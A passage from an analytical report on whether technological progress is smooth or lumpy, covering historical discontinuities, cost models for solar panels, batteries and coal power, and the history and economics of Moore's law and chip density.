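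These 14 jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. That percentage is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even so, the 14 jumps accounted for only 16% of progress in the average trend, measured on a logarithmic scale. Counting smaller and less certain jumps would raise the 16% figure.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes large ones much easier to find where that progress was slow. The energy released by a kilogram of explosive doubled twice in roughly a thousand years, from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times TNT, another eleven doublings. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 7,000 years. If transistor prices suddenly fell by the same factor, they would be only about 15 years ahead of their trend.

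Solar panel prices would have to fall by a factor of about 180,000 at once to get a hundred years ahead of their trend. The 46% fall of 2011–12 put them only about four years ahead, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. The lack of hundred-year jumps in modern cost curves is therefore not surprising and does not rule out large inventions.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If British warships are assumed to have grown exponentially in size, the ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and a curve that allows for this reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

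Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record working temperature of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new compound put the record 140 years ahead of that trend, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in rate as a quick observation that needs checking.

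### How the choice of metric decides the result

AI Impacts found most jumps in features of products that were not the main purpose of the people who made them.

| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps of more than 10 years per trend | Jumps of more than 100 years per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
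| Main performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Anyone with enough money and ambition can build an enormous ship, whether or not it is useful. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. It is harder to raise a product's overall value by sacrificing everything else for one feature.

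Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an extra early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs, compared with about $10,400 for TNT. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb and the nuclear price rests partly on an anecdote. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the contrast may arise because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually many small ones to find.

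We can learn only a limited amount about cost curves from either search for jumps, because Sood and colleagues had no cost data and very few of AI Impacts' 38 trends concern costs.

The record for a task can jump even when the technology that sets it has been improving gradually. Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 351 years. A chart of aircraft speed shows no jump in 1919. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they did not affect the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then they were far faster than ships.

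Progress is sometimes smoother when measured across all the technologies that serve a purpose than when measured for one of them. When gas-discharge lamps stagnated, arc-discharge lamps kept improving, so a buyer who only wanted efficient lighting still saw progress. AI Impacts notes that trends in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in the underlying technology. The broader measure is smooth if a new technology takes over when it is about as good as the old one, but jumps if something delays its adoption until it is much better.

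Technologies that serve the same function can show a jump on one measure and none on another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried 98 words in 16 hours, while ships took more than a week. For a short message, this was a jump equal to more than 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts found no jumps between 1840 and 2015 in the data capacity of a link multiplied by its length.

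A record for the best device changes the day someone breaks it, but most people use the average product, which improves later. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about three weeks, and Alcock and Brown's first nonstop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. AI Impacts notes that the first version of a major technology almost always has very little practical value, although nuclear weapons are an exception.

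Suppose a new lamp is twice as efficient as the old one and its share of sales grows by ten percentage points a year. The efficiency of the best lamp on sale doubles in the first year and then stops improving. The efficiency of the average lamp sold rises by 10% in the first year and by slightly less each year after that, falling to 5% in the tenth. Slow adoption spreads one jump over ten years of fairly steady progress. Since most cost curves follow average or typical prices, they can be smooth even when the inventions behind them are not.

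### Hanson's argument and the problem of thresholds

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist argues that innovation is mostly not lumpy. He reads the research as showing that most innovation is "lots of little things", with a few bigger ones once in a while. He adds that academic progress is not lumpy in any field when measured by citations. He uses this to argue against the idea that a single AI developer could suddenly pull far ahead by finding one large improvement.

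AI Impacts attributes a small share of progress to large jumps, which fits his view, but the citation evidence supports it less strongly. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page about the term, questions whether a distribution as skewed as that of citations counts as smooth. If citations are equally skewed in every field, no field is unusually lumpy, but a few papers may still matter far more than the rest. Returns on patents are also highly skewed, though they depend partly on market size.

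A stronger objection is that performance can jump even if most improvements are small. According to the wiki page, many small insights may change performance very little until the last one needed is in place. Transatlantic flight worked this way, and long-range missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it starts out very fast. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, whereas the fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of crossings flew at 288 knots. Rockets could have improved by tiny steps for decades, and the first one to cross would still have broken the record by a huge margin.

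Such a leap can be predictable. Grace points out that anyone tracking rocket speeds could have foreseen this one, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and the speed needed for the crossing was known.

Thresholds of this kind should disturb cost curves less. A cost curve normally starts when a working product is already on sale, so the change from useless to useful happens before its first point. A cost curve for non-stop transatlantic passenger flights, for example, has no points for the years when no aircraft could make the trip. Once the product exists, a 1% saving lowers its cost by 1% even if nothing else improves.

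## Engineering accounts of solar panels, batteries and older industries

A price record shows how much cheaper a product became, but not why. Engineers can find out why by writing the cost as a formula of measurable quantities, such as the amount of material in the product and the size of the factory, and calculating how much the change in each one saved. This tests the averaging explanation more directly than prices do, because it shows how many causes there were and how unequal their effects were.

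### How a cost model divides the savings

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, built such a model for solar panels. In simplified form, their formula is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (rated power × yield)

The cost of silicon depends on its price, the area and thickness of the wafers (the thin slices that become solar cells), and how much silicon the saws waste. The cost of other materials, such as glass and metal paste, is proportional to area. Plant costs, which consist of labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, fall by 17% per panel with each doubling of plant size. Rated power is proportional to area times efficiency, the fraction of sunlight that the panel converts to electricity. Yield is the fraction of output that is not faulty.

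Because many of these quantities multiply one another, their savings overlap. Suppose a product contains 10 grams of silicon at $1 a gram. Engineers halve the amount, and the price falls to 20 cents a gram. The cost drops from $10 to $1, a saving of $9. But the smaller amount alone would have saved $5 and the lower price alone $8, a total of $13. If we count the amount first, we credit it with $5 and the price with $4. If we count the price first, we credit it with $8 and the amount with only $1.

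McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, split the overlap evenly, which here would credit $3.00 to the amount and $6.00 to the price. Kavlak and colleagues divide the saving in proportion to the logarithm of each change. Halving the amount then accounts for ln 2/ln 10, or 30%, of the saving from a tenfold fall in cost, so $2.71 is credited to the amount and $6.29 to the price. The parts add up to the total under both methods, but the credit for an improvement still depends on what else changed.

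Kavlak and colleagues apply their rule separately to silicon, other materials and plant costs, all of which efficiency affects. From 1980 to 2001, efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, a change of 0.49 in its logarithm. Together, the three costs had a logarithmic average of about $12.30 per watt over the period. Multiplying this by 0.49 gives a saving of about $6 per watt from higher efficiency.

### Solar panels: many causes, but no agreed list

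The cost of a typical panel fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. The last column below is this report's own calculation from Kavlak and colleagues' figures. It measures the shares in logarithms, as a cost curve does.

| Cause | Change, 1980–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of whole fall in dollars | Share of whole fall in log cost |
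|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| Cost of other materials per area | Down about 85% | 22% | 14% | 21% | 19% |
| Silicon price | $126 to $26 per kg | 18% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Silicon used, as thickness including waste | 2.5 mm to 0.4 mm | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Wafer area | 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Plant size | 1 to 1,000 MW a year | 8% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
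| Yield | 75% to 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Plant costs at a fixed plant size | – | −5% | 4% | −4% | −1% |

The last two columns differ because 89% of the fall in dollars came before 2001, but only 60% of the fall in log cost did. Larger plants mattered most after 2001, when each dollar saved was a much larger fraction of the price, so plant size was as important as efficiency when the fall is measured in logarithms.

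No cause accounts for more than a fifth of the fall in log cost, and the effective number of causes is about six. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this even spread may help explain why costs fell fairly steadily. But they compare only three years, so they cannot show how steadily each cause changed in between. For example, their table does not show the surge in silicon prices during a shortage from 2005 to 2008. Also, a total with six equal, independent causes would still fluctuate about 40% as much as a total with only one. For the total to be much smoother than that, the individual causes must be fairly smooth too.

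An earlier model, from Nemet's *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (2005; final version 2006), estimated the effects of seven factors on the cost of solar panels from 1975 to 2001. Plant size, efficiency and the cost of silicon had the largest estimated effects. According to Nemet's *Solar Photovoltaics* (2012), these three factors explain almost all of the fall in cost.

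For 1980 to 2001, the 2006 version attributes 46% of the fall to plant size, compared with 8% in the later study. Most of the difference comes from how the models are built:

- Nemet assumed that larger plants lower all costs. Kavlak and colleagues applied the effect only to plant costs, which were 31% of the total in 1980 and 57% in 2001, although they assumed a stronger effect on those costs.
- Nemet measured plant size in watts, so a plant that made more efficient panels counted as a larger plant. Typical plants grew 13-fold in watts over this period but less than fivefold in panels.
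- Nemet left out savings on materials other than silicon.

The later model avoids some double-counting and includes a more complete list of costs. Still, how much of the cost change is attributed to a few main causes depends heavily on such modeling choices, even when researchers study the same product over the same years.

The mix of causes also changed, which helps explain why solar prices did not fall at a stable rate. Nemet cites a list of the twenty most important improvements in solar technology, almost all of which date from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, when the United States spent more than a billion dollars on solar research. Prices fell fast in those years. They fell fast again after 2007, as manufacturers built far larger plants. Typical plant size grew 75-fold between 2001 and 2012.

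### The inventions behind each cause

Cost models explain changes in cost through measurable quantities, such as efficiency, rather than inventions. Solar panel efficiency rose because engineers textured the wafers, coated them to reduce reflection and treated their surfaces, among other changes. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) searched the literature and consulted experts to identify such changes. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, their paper, lists 81 innovations since 1970. About half affected the panels, and the others affected the rest of the installation, such as the electronics and mounting.

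They estimated the effect of one of them, the wire saw, in detail. Until the 1980s, manufacturers cut silicon blocks into wafers with a circular saw with its cutting edge on the inside. Wire saws wasted less silicon and worked faster. With the technology of about 1980, switching to them would have lowered the cost of a panel from $29 to $24 per watt, and 88% of this saving would have come from using less silicon.

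This is a cut of about 18%, which matches the step size that the volatility of solar prices implies if all steps are equal. It accounts for 19% of the fall in dollars between 1980 and 2012, but only 6% of the fall in log cost. The saving also came gradually. Early wire saws cut thin wafers slowly, the wafers broke more easily in later steps, and the wire, slurry and glue cost more than the old saw's supplies until the mid-1990s. Engineers had to adjust the wire's speed and tension, the abrasive powder and much else. A large invention therefore does not necessarily cause a sudden drop in costs, even at the factories that adopt it.

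The total of 81 depends on how finely one divides an invention. Kavlak and colleagues count Czochralski growth, a way of pulling a single crystal out of molten silicon, as one innovation, although it includes separate improvements to the pulling rod, the seed crystal and the optical sensors that control the crystal's diameter. They warn against drawing conclusions from the count for this reason and because innovations do not affect costs equally.

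Counting one invention as several smaller ones makes progress look less lumpy without making costs any smoother. In the averaging model, dividing a step into ten parts that always arrive together leaves the variance unchanged. The parts average out only if each could have come earlier or later, or failed, without affecting the others.

Solar innovations were not all independent. Some changed several quantities at once, as the wire saw did, and many came from the same few industries, above all semiconductors and electronics. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon that chipmakers had rejected. In their 2018 paper, Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry contributed at most 23% of the cost reduction. They also attribute 59% of the reduction to public and private research and development, and 22% to economies of scale. A cut in research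 budgets could therefore slow progress on efficiency, wafer size and silicon use at the same time.

Improving one quantity can also worsen another. Larger and thinner wafers save money but can lower the yield. The industry took ideas from varied sources. Nemet traces wire saws to the manufacture of radial tyres and screen printing to lithography. Borrowed methods usually needed further work. For instance, most of the silver pastes that electronics makers printed onto circuits in the 1970s did not suit silicon, so solar researchers developed new ones.

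Some savings came from sources other than invention. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues roughly calculated that bulk discounts and clustering among manufacturers contributed most to the savings on materials other than silicon from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that all the influences on each material were equally important, so this result mainly illustrates the method.

Progress was also uneven across the installation as a whole. MIT News reports that "soft technology", the processes for designing and deploying a solar energy system, contributed far less to falling costs than researchers had previously estimated.

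### Major inventions and later refinements

Two older histories compare the savings from inventions with the savings from later work on them. Around 1960, the economist John Enos studied the successive processes that refiners used to crack heavy oil into petrol. He found that improving a process after its introduction contributed more to progress than introducing it.

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, had access to thirty years of detailed cost records from DuPont's plants for making rayon, an artificial fibre. He concluded that technical change explained a very high proportion of the gains in efficiency. At most of the plants, minor changes together saved more than major ones.

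Both histories support the view that many small steps drive a cost curve. But a process such as cracking can't be refined until it has been invented, so a major invention can contribute little at first and still determine when a long series of savings begins. The savings then arrive in bursts, which average out less well than independent steps. The result also depends on how steps are divided into major and minor. If the first working version of a process is crude, even obvious repairs count as later progress.

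### Batteries: grouping the causes

The price of lithium-ion battery cells has fallen by about 97% since they went on sale in 1991. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, applied the same kind of model to cylindrical cells of one standard size. They estimated that manufacturing costs fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour of storage in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s.

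In the model by Ziegler and colleagues, the largest single contribution, 23% of the fall in cost, came from fitting more charge capacity into the cathode, the cell's positive electrode. Capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours per cell, so each cell stored more energy for nearly the same casing and labour. But this change overlaps with others, such as better electrode materials and thinner metal foils. When they grouped all of these as "charge density", the group accounted for 38% of the fall.

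| Cause | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Higher charge density | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Larger plants and lower plant costs | 14% |
| Fuller use of the cathode's capacity | 9.5% |
| Cheaper anode materials, electrolyte and separator | 5–7% each |
| Cheaper casing and metal foils | 1–2% each |
| Better yields | 2% |
| Larger foil area | −2.5% |

By these figures, the effective number of causes is about five. If we instead count all the savings on materials prices, which total 39%, as one cause, the number falls to about three, so it depends on how we group the causes. Uncertain data matter less for the main result. Charge density's share stayed between 34% and 43% for all the plausible values Ziegler and colleagues tried, while the share of plant size and plant costs ranged from 1% to 26%.

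Ziegler and colleagues attribute about half of the total reduction in battery costs to advances in chemistry and materials science. MIT News quotes the conclusion that the improvement came from "a diverse set of efforts and many people". Chemists could combine many cathode and anode materials, and factories could often use a new material without redesigning the rest of the cell. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this low design complexity may explain the rapid progress, as the search models would predict, but they did not measure it.

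### Coal-fired electricity: a floor that moves

A few causes can produce a large fall in cost. In the United States, the cost of generating a kilowatt-hour from coal fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. McNerney and colleagues attribute 55% of the fall to improvements in thermal efficiency, the fraction of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. Another 26% came from running plants closer to full capacity, 12% from cheaper construction and 11% from cheaper operation and maintenance. The effective number of causes is about three, half as many as for solar panels.

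Cheaper construction received only 12% of the credit, even though construction costs fell by a factor of 5.4, because plants were also producing more electricity for each unit of capacity. That left less construction cost per kilowatt-hour to save. Without the other improvements, its share would have been much larger.

Thermal efficiency is a single cause in the model, but many engineering changes contributed to it. Engineers raised the temperature and pressure of the steam, altered the heat cycle and improved the boilers, turbines and generators. The earliest plants were less than 3% efficient, and average efficiency had passed 30% by the 1960s. It then stayed at 32–34% for half a century, because further gains required more expensive plants and were constrained by thermodynamic limits.

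The total cost rose 57% between 1970 and 2006, mostly because construction became more expensive. Pollution controls, longer building times and smaller plants all raised construction costs. The pollution controls also changed what a coal plant had to do, so the later costs are partly those of a different product.

The price of coal had little effect on the long-run fall in generating costs, but a large effect over shorter periods. Between 1968 and 1978, it alone raised those costs by 64%. The price has no long-term trend, and McNerney and colleagues could not rule out that it follows a random walk without drift. They argue that a traded commodity should behave this way, because buyers who foresaw a large, lasting rise would hoard coal now and push up today's price.

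While efficiency was improving tenfold, each kilowatt-hour needed less coal, so the fuel cost per kilowatt-hour could fall even though the price of coal did not. Another tenfold improvement is physically impossible, and raising average efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut the fuel cost by only 23%. Even if construction costs started falling again, fuel would make up a growing share of the total, and the cost of coal power would increasingly rise and fall with the price of coal.

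## Moore's law taken apart

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) splits the growth in the number of components on the most complex chips since 1959 into three factors, much as these cost models split changes in the cost of solar panels and coal. If the number had doubled every year, it would have grown about 65,000-fold by 1975. Chips had become 20 times as large, and finer lines with narrower gaps let 32 times as many components fit in the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, leaving a factor of about 100, which Moore credited to "device and circuit cleverness". Designers wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring, and made the components nearly as small as the line width allowed.

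| Factor | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Share of growth in logarithms | Moore's forecast in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 times | 4.3 | 27% | Same pace |
| Finer dimensions | 32 times | 5.0 | 31% | Same pace |
| Cleverness | About 100 times | 6.7 | 42% | At most another 4 times |

The last factor is whatever the other two do not explain, so it also includes any errors in them. Each factor had several causes. Chips, for example, could get larger only as manufacturers reduced defects. In his *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995), Moore singled out the change from contact printing to projecting the pattern onto the silicon with lenses.

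Moore expected the gains from clever design to run out because the densest memory chip of 1975 had almost no wasted space left. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the number of components every 21 months, and he forecast a doubling about every two years by 1980. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, judges this forecast too pessimistic. Memory chip capacity then quadrupled about every three years, and in the late 1980s designers found a new way to save space by building memory cells in three dimensions.

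Flamm also shows what it takes to get from more components to cheaper ones:

cost per component = processing cost per area × chip area / components per chip

If components per chip quadruple every three years while the area of each one halves, the chip doubles in area. If processing a given area costs the same as before, the cost per component halves, a fall of 21% a year. Cleverer designs let the area of memory chips grow by a factor of only about 1.4 per generation, which raises the fall to 30% a year. Memory prices fell by about that much on average from 1974 to 1995, but unevenly, by 40% a year from 1975 to 1985 and by 20% a year over the next nine years. Late in the 1990s the rate jumped from 12% to 64% a year, which Flamm attributes partly to temporary causes such as swings in demand and fiercer competition.

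### Dennard scaling and its end

Finer dimensions did more than save space. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the rules for shrinking a transistor that became known as Dennard scaling. The main rule is to reduce the voltage by the same factor as the dimensions.

Suppose that engineers reduce both by 30%, the usual step between generations of chipmaking equipment. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance, which falls to 0.7 of its old value, times the square of the voltage, which falls to 0.49. The heat from each square millimetre is therefore

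2.04 × 1.43 × 0.7 × 0.49 = 1.0

times what it was before. As Horowitz, Alon and colleagues put it in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, gates became faster, cheaper and less power-hungry together, though chipmakers never followed the rules completely.

This ended in the mid-2000s. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), engineers found it hard to lower the voltage below one volt, and the insulating layer under the transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. With a fixed voltage, the same 30% shrink doubles the heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds, which the blog dates to 2007. Even at a constant clock speed, heat rises by about 40% per generation. One consequence is "dark silicon", parts of a chip that must stay off while others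 work (Burg and Ausubel, *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, 2021).

Transistor density kept rising, so a chart of transistor counts hardly bends at the point where a chart of clock speeds for the same chips bends sharply.

### One obstacle after another

Chipmakers kept increasing density through a series of quite different changes. The dates below are approximate because they depend on what counts as an early experiment or a first product.

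| Change | What it fixed | Early work | First volume use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-ultraviolet lasers | The light from older lamps had too long a wavelength to print finer lines | 1982 | 1990s |
| Copper wiring | Thin aluminium wires resisted current too much and wore out | 1980s | 1998 |
| 300 mm wafers | Each processing run made too few chips; the new wafers had 2.25 times the area of the old | Early 1990s | About 2001 |
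| Strained silicon | Shrinking alone no longer made transistors fast enough; stretching or squeezing the crystal speeds up the current | Early 1990s | 2003 |
| High-k gates | The gate's insulator leaked; hafnium compounds work in a thicker layer | 1990s | 2007 |
| Fin-shaped transistors | Current leaked through transistors that were switched off; a gate on three sides of a fin controls it better | 1989 | 2011 |
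| Extreme-ultraviolet light | Chipmakers had to print a single fine layer in several passes | Mid-1980s | 2019 |

Most of these inventions took between ten and thirty years to reach the factory. Chip generations were only two or three years apart, so the industry must have had several such projects under way at any time.

Only the two new light sources directly made finer patterns possible. Larger wafers lowered costs without increasing the number of transistors per square millimetre, and the other changes kept small transistors and wires usable. This makes it hard to treat the inventions as separate improvements. A factory that could print finer lines in 2007 but still used the old gate insulator would have made chips that leaked too much power. When a new generation needs all its parts at once, the slowest part can delay the whole generation, and the averaging model does not apply.

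### How S-curves can add up to a line

*The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends like Moore's law as a sum of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then fast, and then approaches a limit while another technology takes over.

Whether the sum looks straight depends on how much the curves overlap. Suppose that every nine years a new technology reaches the midpoint of its S-curve, and that each one eventually multiplies density by ten. The average growth is then 29% a year. If T is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total effect, measured in logarithms, its contribution to the base-10 logarithm of density is

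1 / (1 + 81^(−(t − m)/T))

where t is the year and m the midpoint. Adding up many such curves gives the following growth rates.

| Time from 10% to 90% (T) | Slowest growth of the total | Fastest growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12% a year | 53% a year |
| 9 years | 23% a year | 36% a year |
| 18 years | 29.0% a year | 29.3% a year |

In the last row, the total is almost perfectly straight. Even at the midpoint of its own curve, a technology supplies only 55% of the growth. Its predecessor and successor supply about 20% each, and more distant ones supply the rest.

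Intel's processors look more like the first row. Burg and Ausubel measured transistors per square millimetre, because the number per chip also rises when the chip gets bigger. They fitted six S-curves to the data, with midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In a typical S-curve, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three years. They link the curves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate for the one centred on 1980 and deep-ultraviolet lithography for the one centred on 2008.

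This staircase still looks fairly straight on a logarithmic chart that covers a long period. But six S-curves have 18 adjustable numbers, so they can fit many shapes. Burg and Ausubel also matched inventions to the waves only after fitting the curves, and one firm's product launches are likely to be more uneven than the industry's progress. Even so, S-curves did better than steady exponential growth in their statistical tests, which included a penalty for the extra complexity.

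Overlap between technologies cannot explain why a new one was ready every time. If one technology in the 18-year example never arrived, growth would fall to 12% a year around the time it would have reached its midpoint, and density would stay ten times lower than planned from then on.

### Steering to the trend

Chips may have stayed near the line because chipmakers aimed for it. Flamm calls Moore's law through the 1980s a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". A firm might have earned more by developing chips more slowly if its competitors had too, but each firm expected the others to keep to the timetable, so it had to keep to it as well. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, quotes Moore's view that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

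In the 1990s, the industry wrote down the timetable. In *International Technology Roadmaps*, Spencer and Seidel describe how about 200 people from American firms, universities and government met in Texas in November 1992 to plan the next 15 years of chipmaking. Eleven working groups listed what each part of the process would need. They also divided up a target cost for processing a square centimetre of silicon, with lithography allowed 35%.

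The planners concluded that too much investment was going into fabrication compared with design, testing and packaging. The following year SEMATECH, an industry research consortium that the US government partly funded, started programmes in the neglected areas. The 1994 roadmap assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted this, but the participants could not agree on how to forecast a slowdown.

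Engineers shifted effort to lagging parts before there were any roadmaps. Chip design was one such part, since a chip with twice as many transistors once took twice as many engineers to design. According to The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022), design software removed this obstacle in the 1980s, and without the software chips would have stopped at around 150,000 transistors.

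Such steering makes improvement steps depend on one another in a way that smooths the total, because a delay in one area brings more work there or in another area that can make up for it. In the averaging model, by contrast, steps are linked by shared good or bad luck, which makes progress more erratic. Suppose chance pushes density about 10% off course each year. If nobody responds, the typical distance from the trend after forty years is a factor of 1.9. If engineers close half of the remaining gap every year, the typical distance never exceeds about 12%.

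The historical record only partly supports the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. The number of components on a chip had been doubling every year before Moore published his forecast, so a shared target cannot explain the start of the trend. Chipmakers also didn't simply follow the roadmaps. They introduced the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, although the 1994 edition had scheduled it for 2004. Flamm thinks that competition from Korea and Taiwan may have contributed to the faster pace, and that it may be impossible to tell how much coordination contributed.

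The same roadmaps also planned for faster clocks and lower voltages, but both trends stalled in the 2000s while density kept rising. The same firms used the same planning process for all three, but engineers had good alternatives only for density when one approach stopped working. A target can direct effort to the part that lags, but it does not guarantee that the part can be improved.

### The cost of keeping pace

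Keeping to the timetable also took ever more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They divided the combined research budgets of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the average income of graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose about 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, and they assumed that transistors per chip grew at a steady 35% a year over the same period.

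The 18-fold increase in research effort depends on which research counts. Bloom and colleagues get a factor of 8 if they include only the share of each firm's research that its patents link to semiconductors, and 26 with a broader measure. Every version shows a large increase. They also assume that density grew at a steady 35% a year. If that growth slowed, research became even less productive than they estimate.

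Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to describing this as ideas getting "harder" to find. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more work than the first. The objection to the word is fair, because it is unclear why a constant percentage should be the natural standard of progress. But it doesn't change the finding that keeping the line straight took rising effort, as in the search models whose pool of methods never changes.

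Chipmakers could afford growing research budgets because their market grew. By Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of American GDP in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997. Cheaper chips led to new uses, and the revenue from those uses paid for the next round of research. But the estimates cannot show how fast density would have risen with a constant research budget, because the budget never stayed constant.

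### The position in 2025 and 2026

For decades, a new generation of equipment halved the area of a component, doubling density. The gains are now much smaller. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, in 2025. The name does not refer to the size of any part. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reports that N2 fits 15% more transistors into a given area than the earlier N3E process for a typical mix of circuits, and up to 20% more for logic alone. TSMC's next process, A16, moves the power supply to the back of the chip and adds at most another 10% to density.

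Whether transistors are still getting cheaper depends on the price of a wafer, which TSMC does not publish. Design & Reuse cites media reports of at least $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, compared with about $20,000 for the previous generation. With 15% more transistors per wafer, each transistor would cost 30% more. PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* reports a price of $22,000 to $24,000, which would keep the cost per transistor within about 4% of the previous generation's.

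Neither price would continue the old trend, and the change began well before 2025. Live in the Future cites data from Milind Shah, a Google engineer, in which the cost per transistor has been flat or rising since 2012. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, also finds that costs levelled off years ago and estimates that they are now rising. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make with TSMC's N5 process and about $11 with A16. He pieced together much of the data and is more confident of the direction of the change than of the dollar amounts. One reason for the rise is that a factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month now costs $28–30 billion, up from about $16 billion for N5.

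Moore's law now holds much better for transistor density than for cost per transistor. Bajarin argues that leading-edge chipmaking would have slowed drastically if AI companies were not willing to pay for it. These companies care less about cost per transistor than about computation per watt or per dollar of equipment, which designers can improve even if transistors don't get cheaper.

Manufacturers can also build larger systems by packaging several chips together. Defects still limit the size of a chip, as they did in 1975. If fatal defects fall at random and average one per ten square centimetres, only 45% of chips with an area of eight square centimetres work, compared with 82% of chips a quarter of that size. Manufacturers can test the small chips, discard the bad ones and join four good ones in one package. The package adds its own costs and failures, and it does not make the transistors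 smaller.

The remaining gains in density also depend more on design. Imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the main chipmakers, published a new roadmap in 2026. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) reports that the spacing between transistor gates will approach its practical limit after about 2030. Engineers must then save space by reducing the height of each standard cell (a small ready-made block of circuitry) instead of its width. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* describes a reduction from six wiring tracks per cell in today's N2 generation to three, once manufacturers can stack two transistors on top of each other, which imec expects in the early 2030s. With the same track spacing, halving the number of tracks would double density, a one-time gain.

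## Factory studies and wartime production

For half a century, chipmakers' output and research budgets grew together, so the history of chips cannot show whether making more of a product makes it cheaper. Most technologies pose the same problem, because Wright's and Moore's laws fit equally well when production grows exponentially. If production lowers costs, cost curves are smooth partly because production grows smoothly, and they should flatten when that growth stops. If it doesn't, the two trends merely coincide. Researchers have tried to determine whether production lowers costs by studying single factories and the Second World War, when military orders rose and fell abruptly.

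### What people discover by running a factory

In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied two new machines at a large computer manufacturer. One used a laser to inspect dots of solder paste on circuit boards. The other, a robot arm with a camera, placed chips on those dots. Once the machines were in the factories, users found 27 problems serious enough to repair, and 22 of them surprised both the users and the designers.

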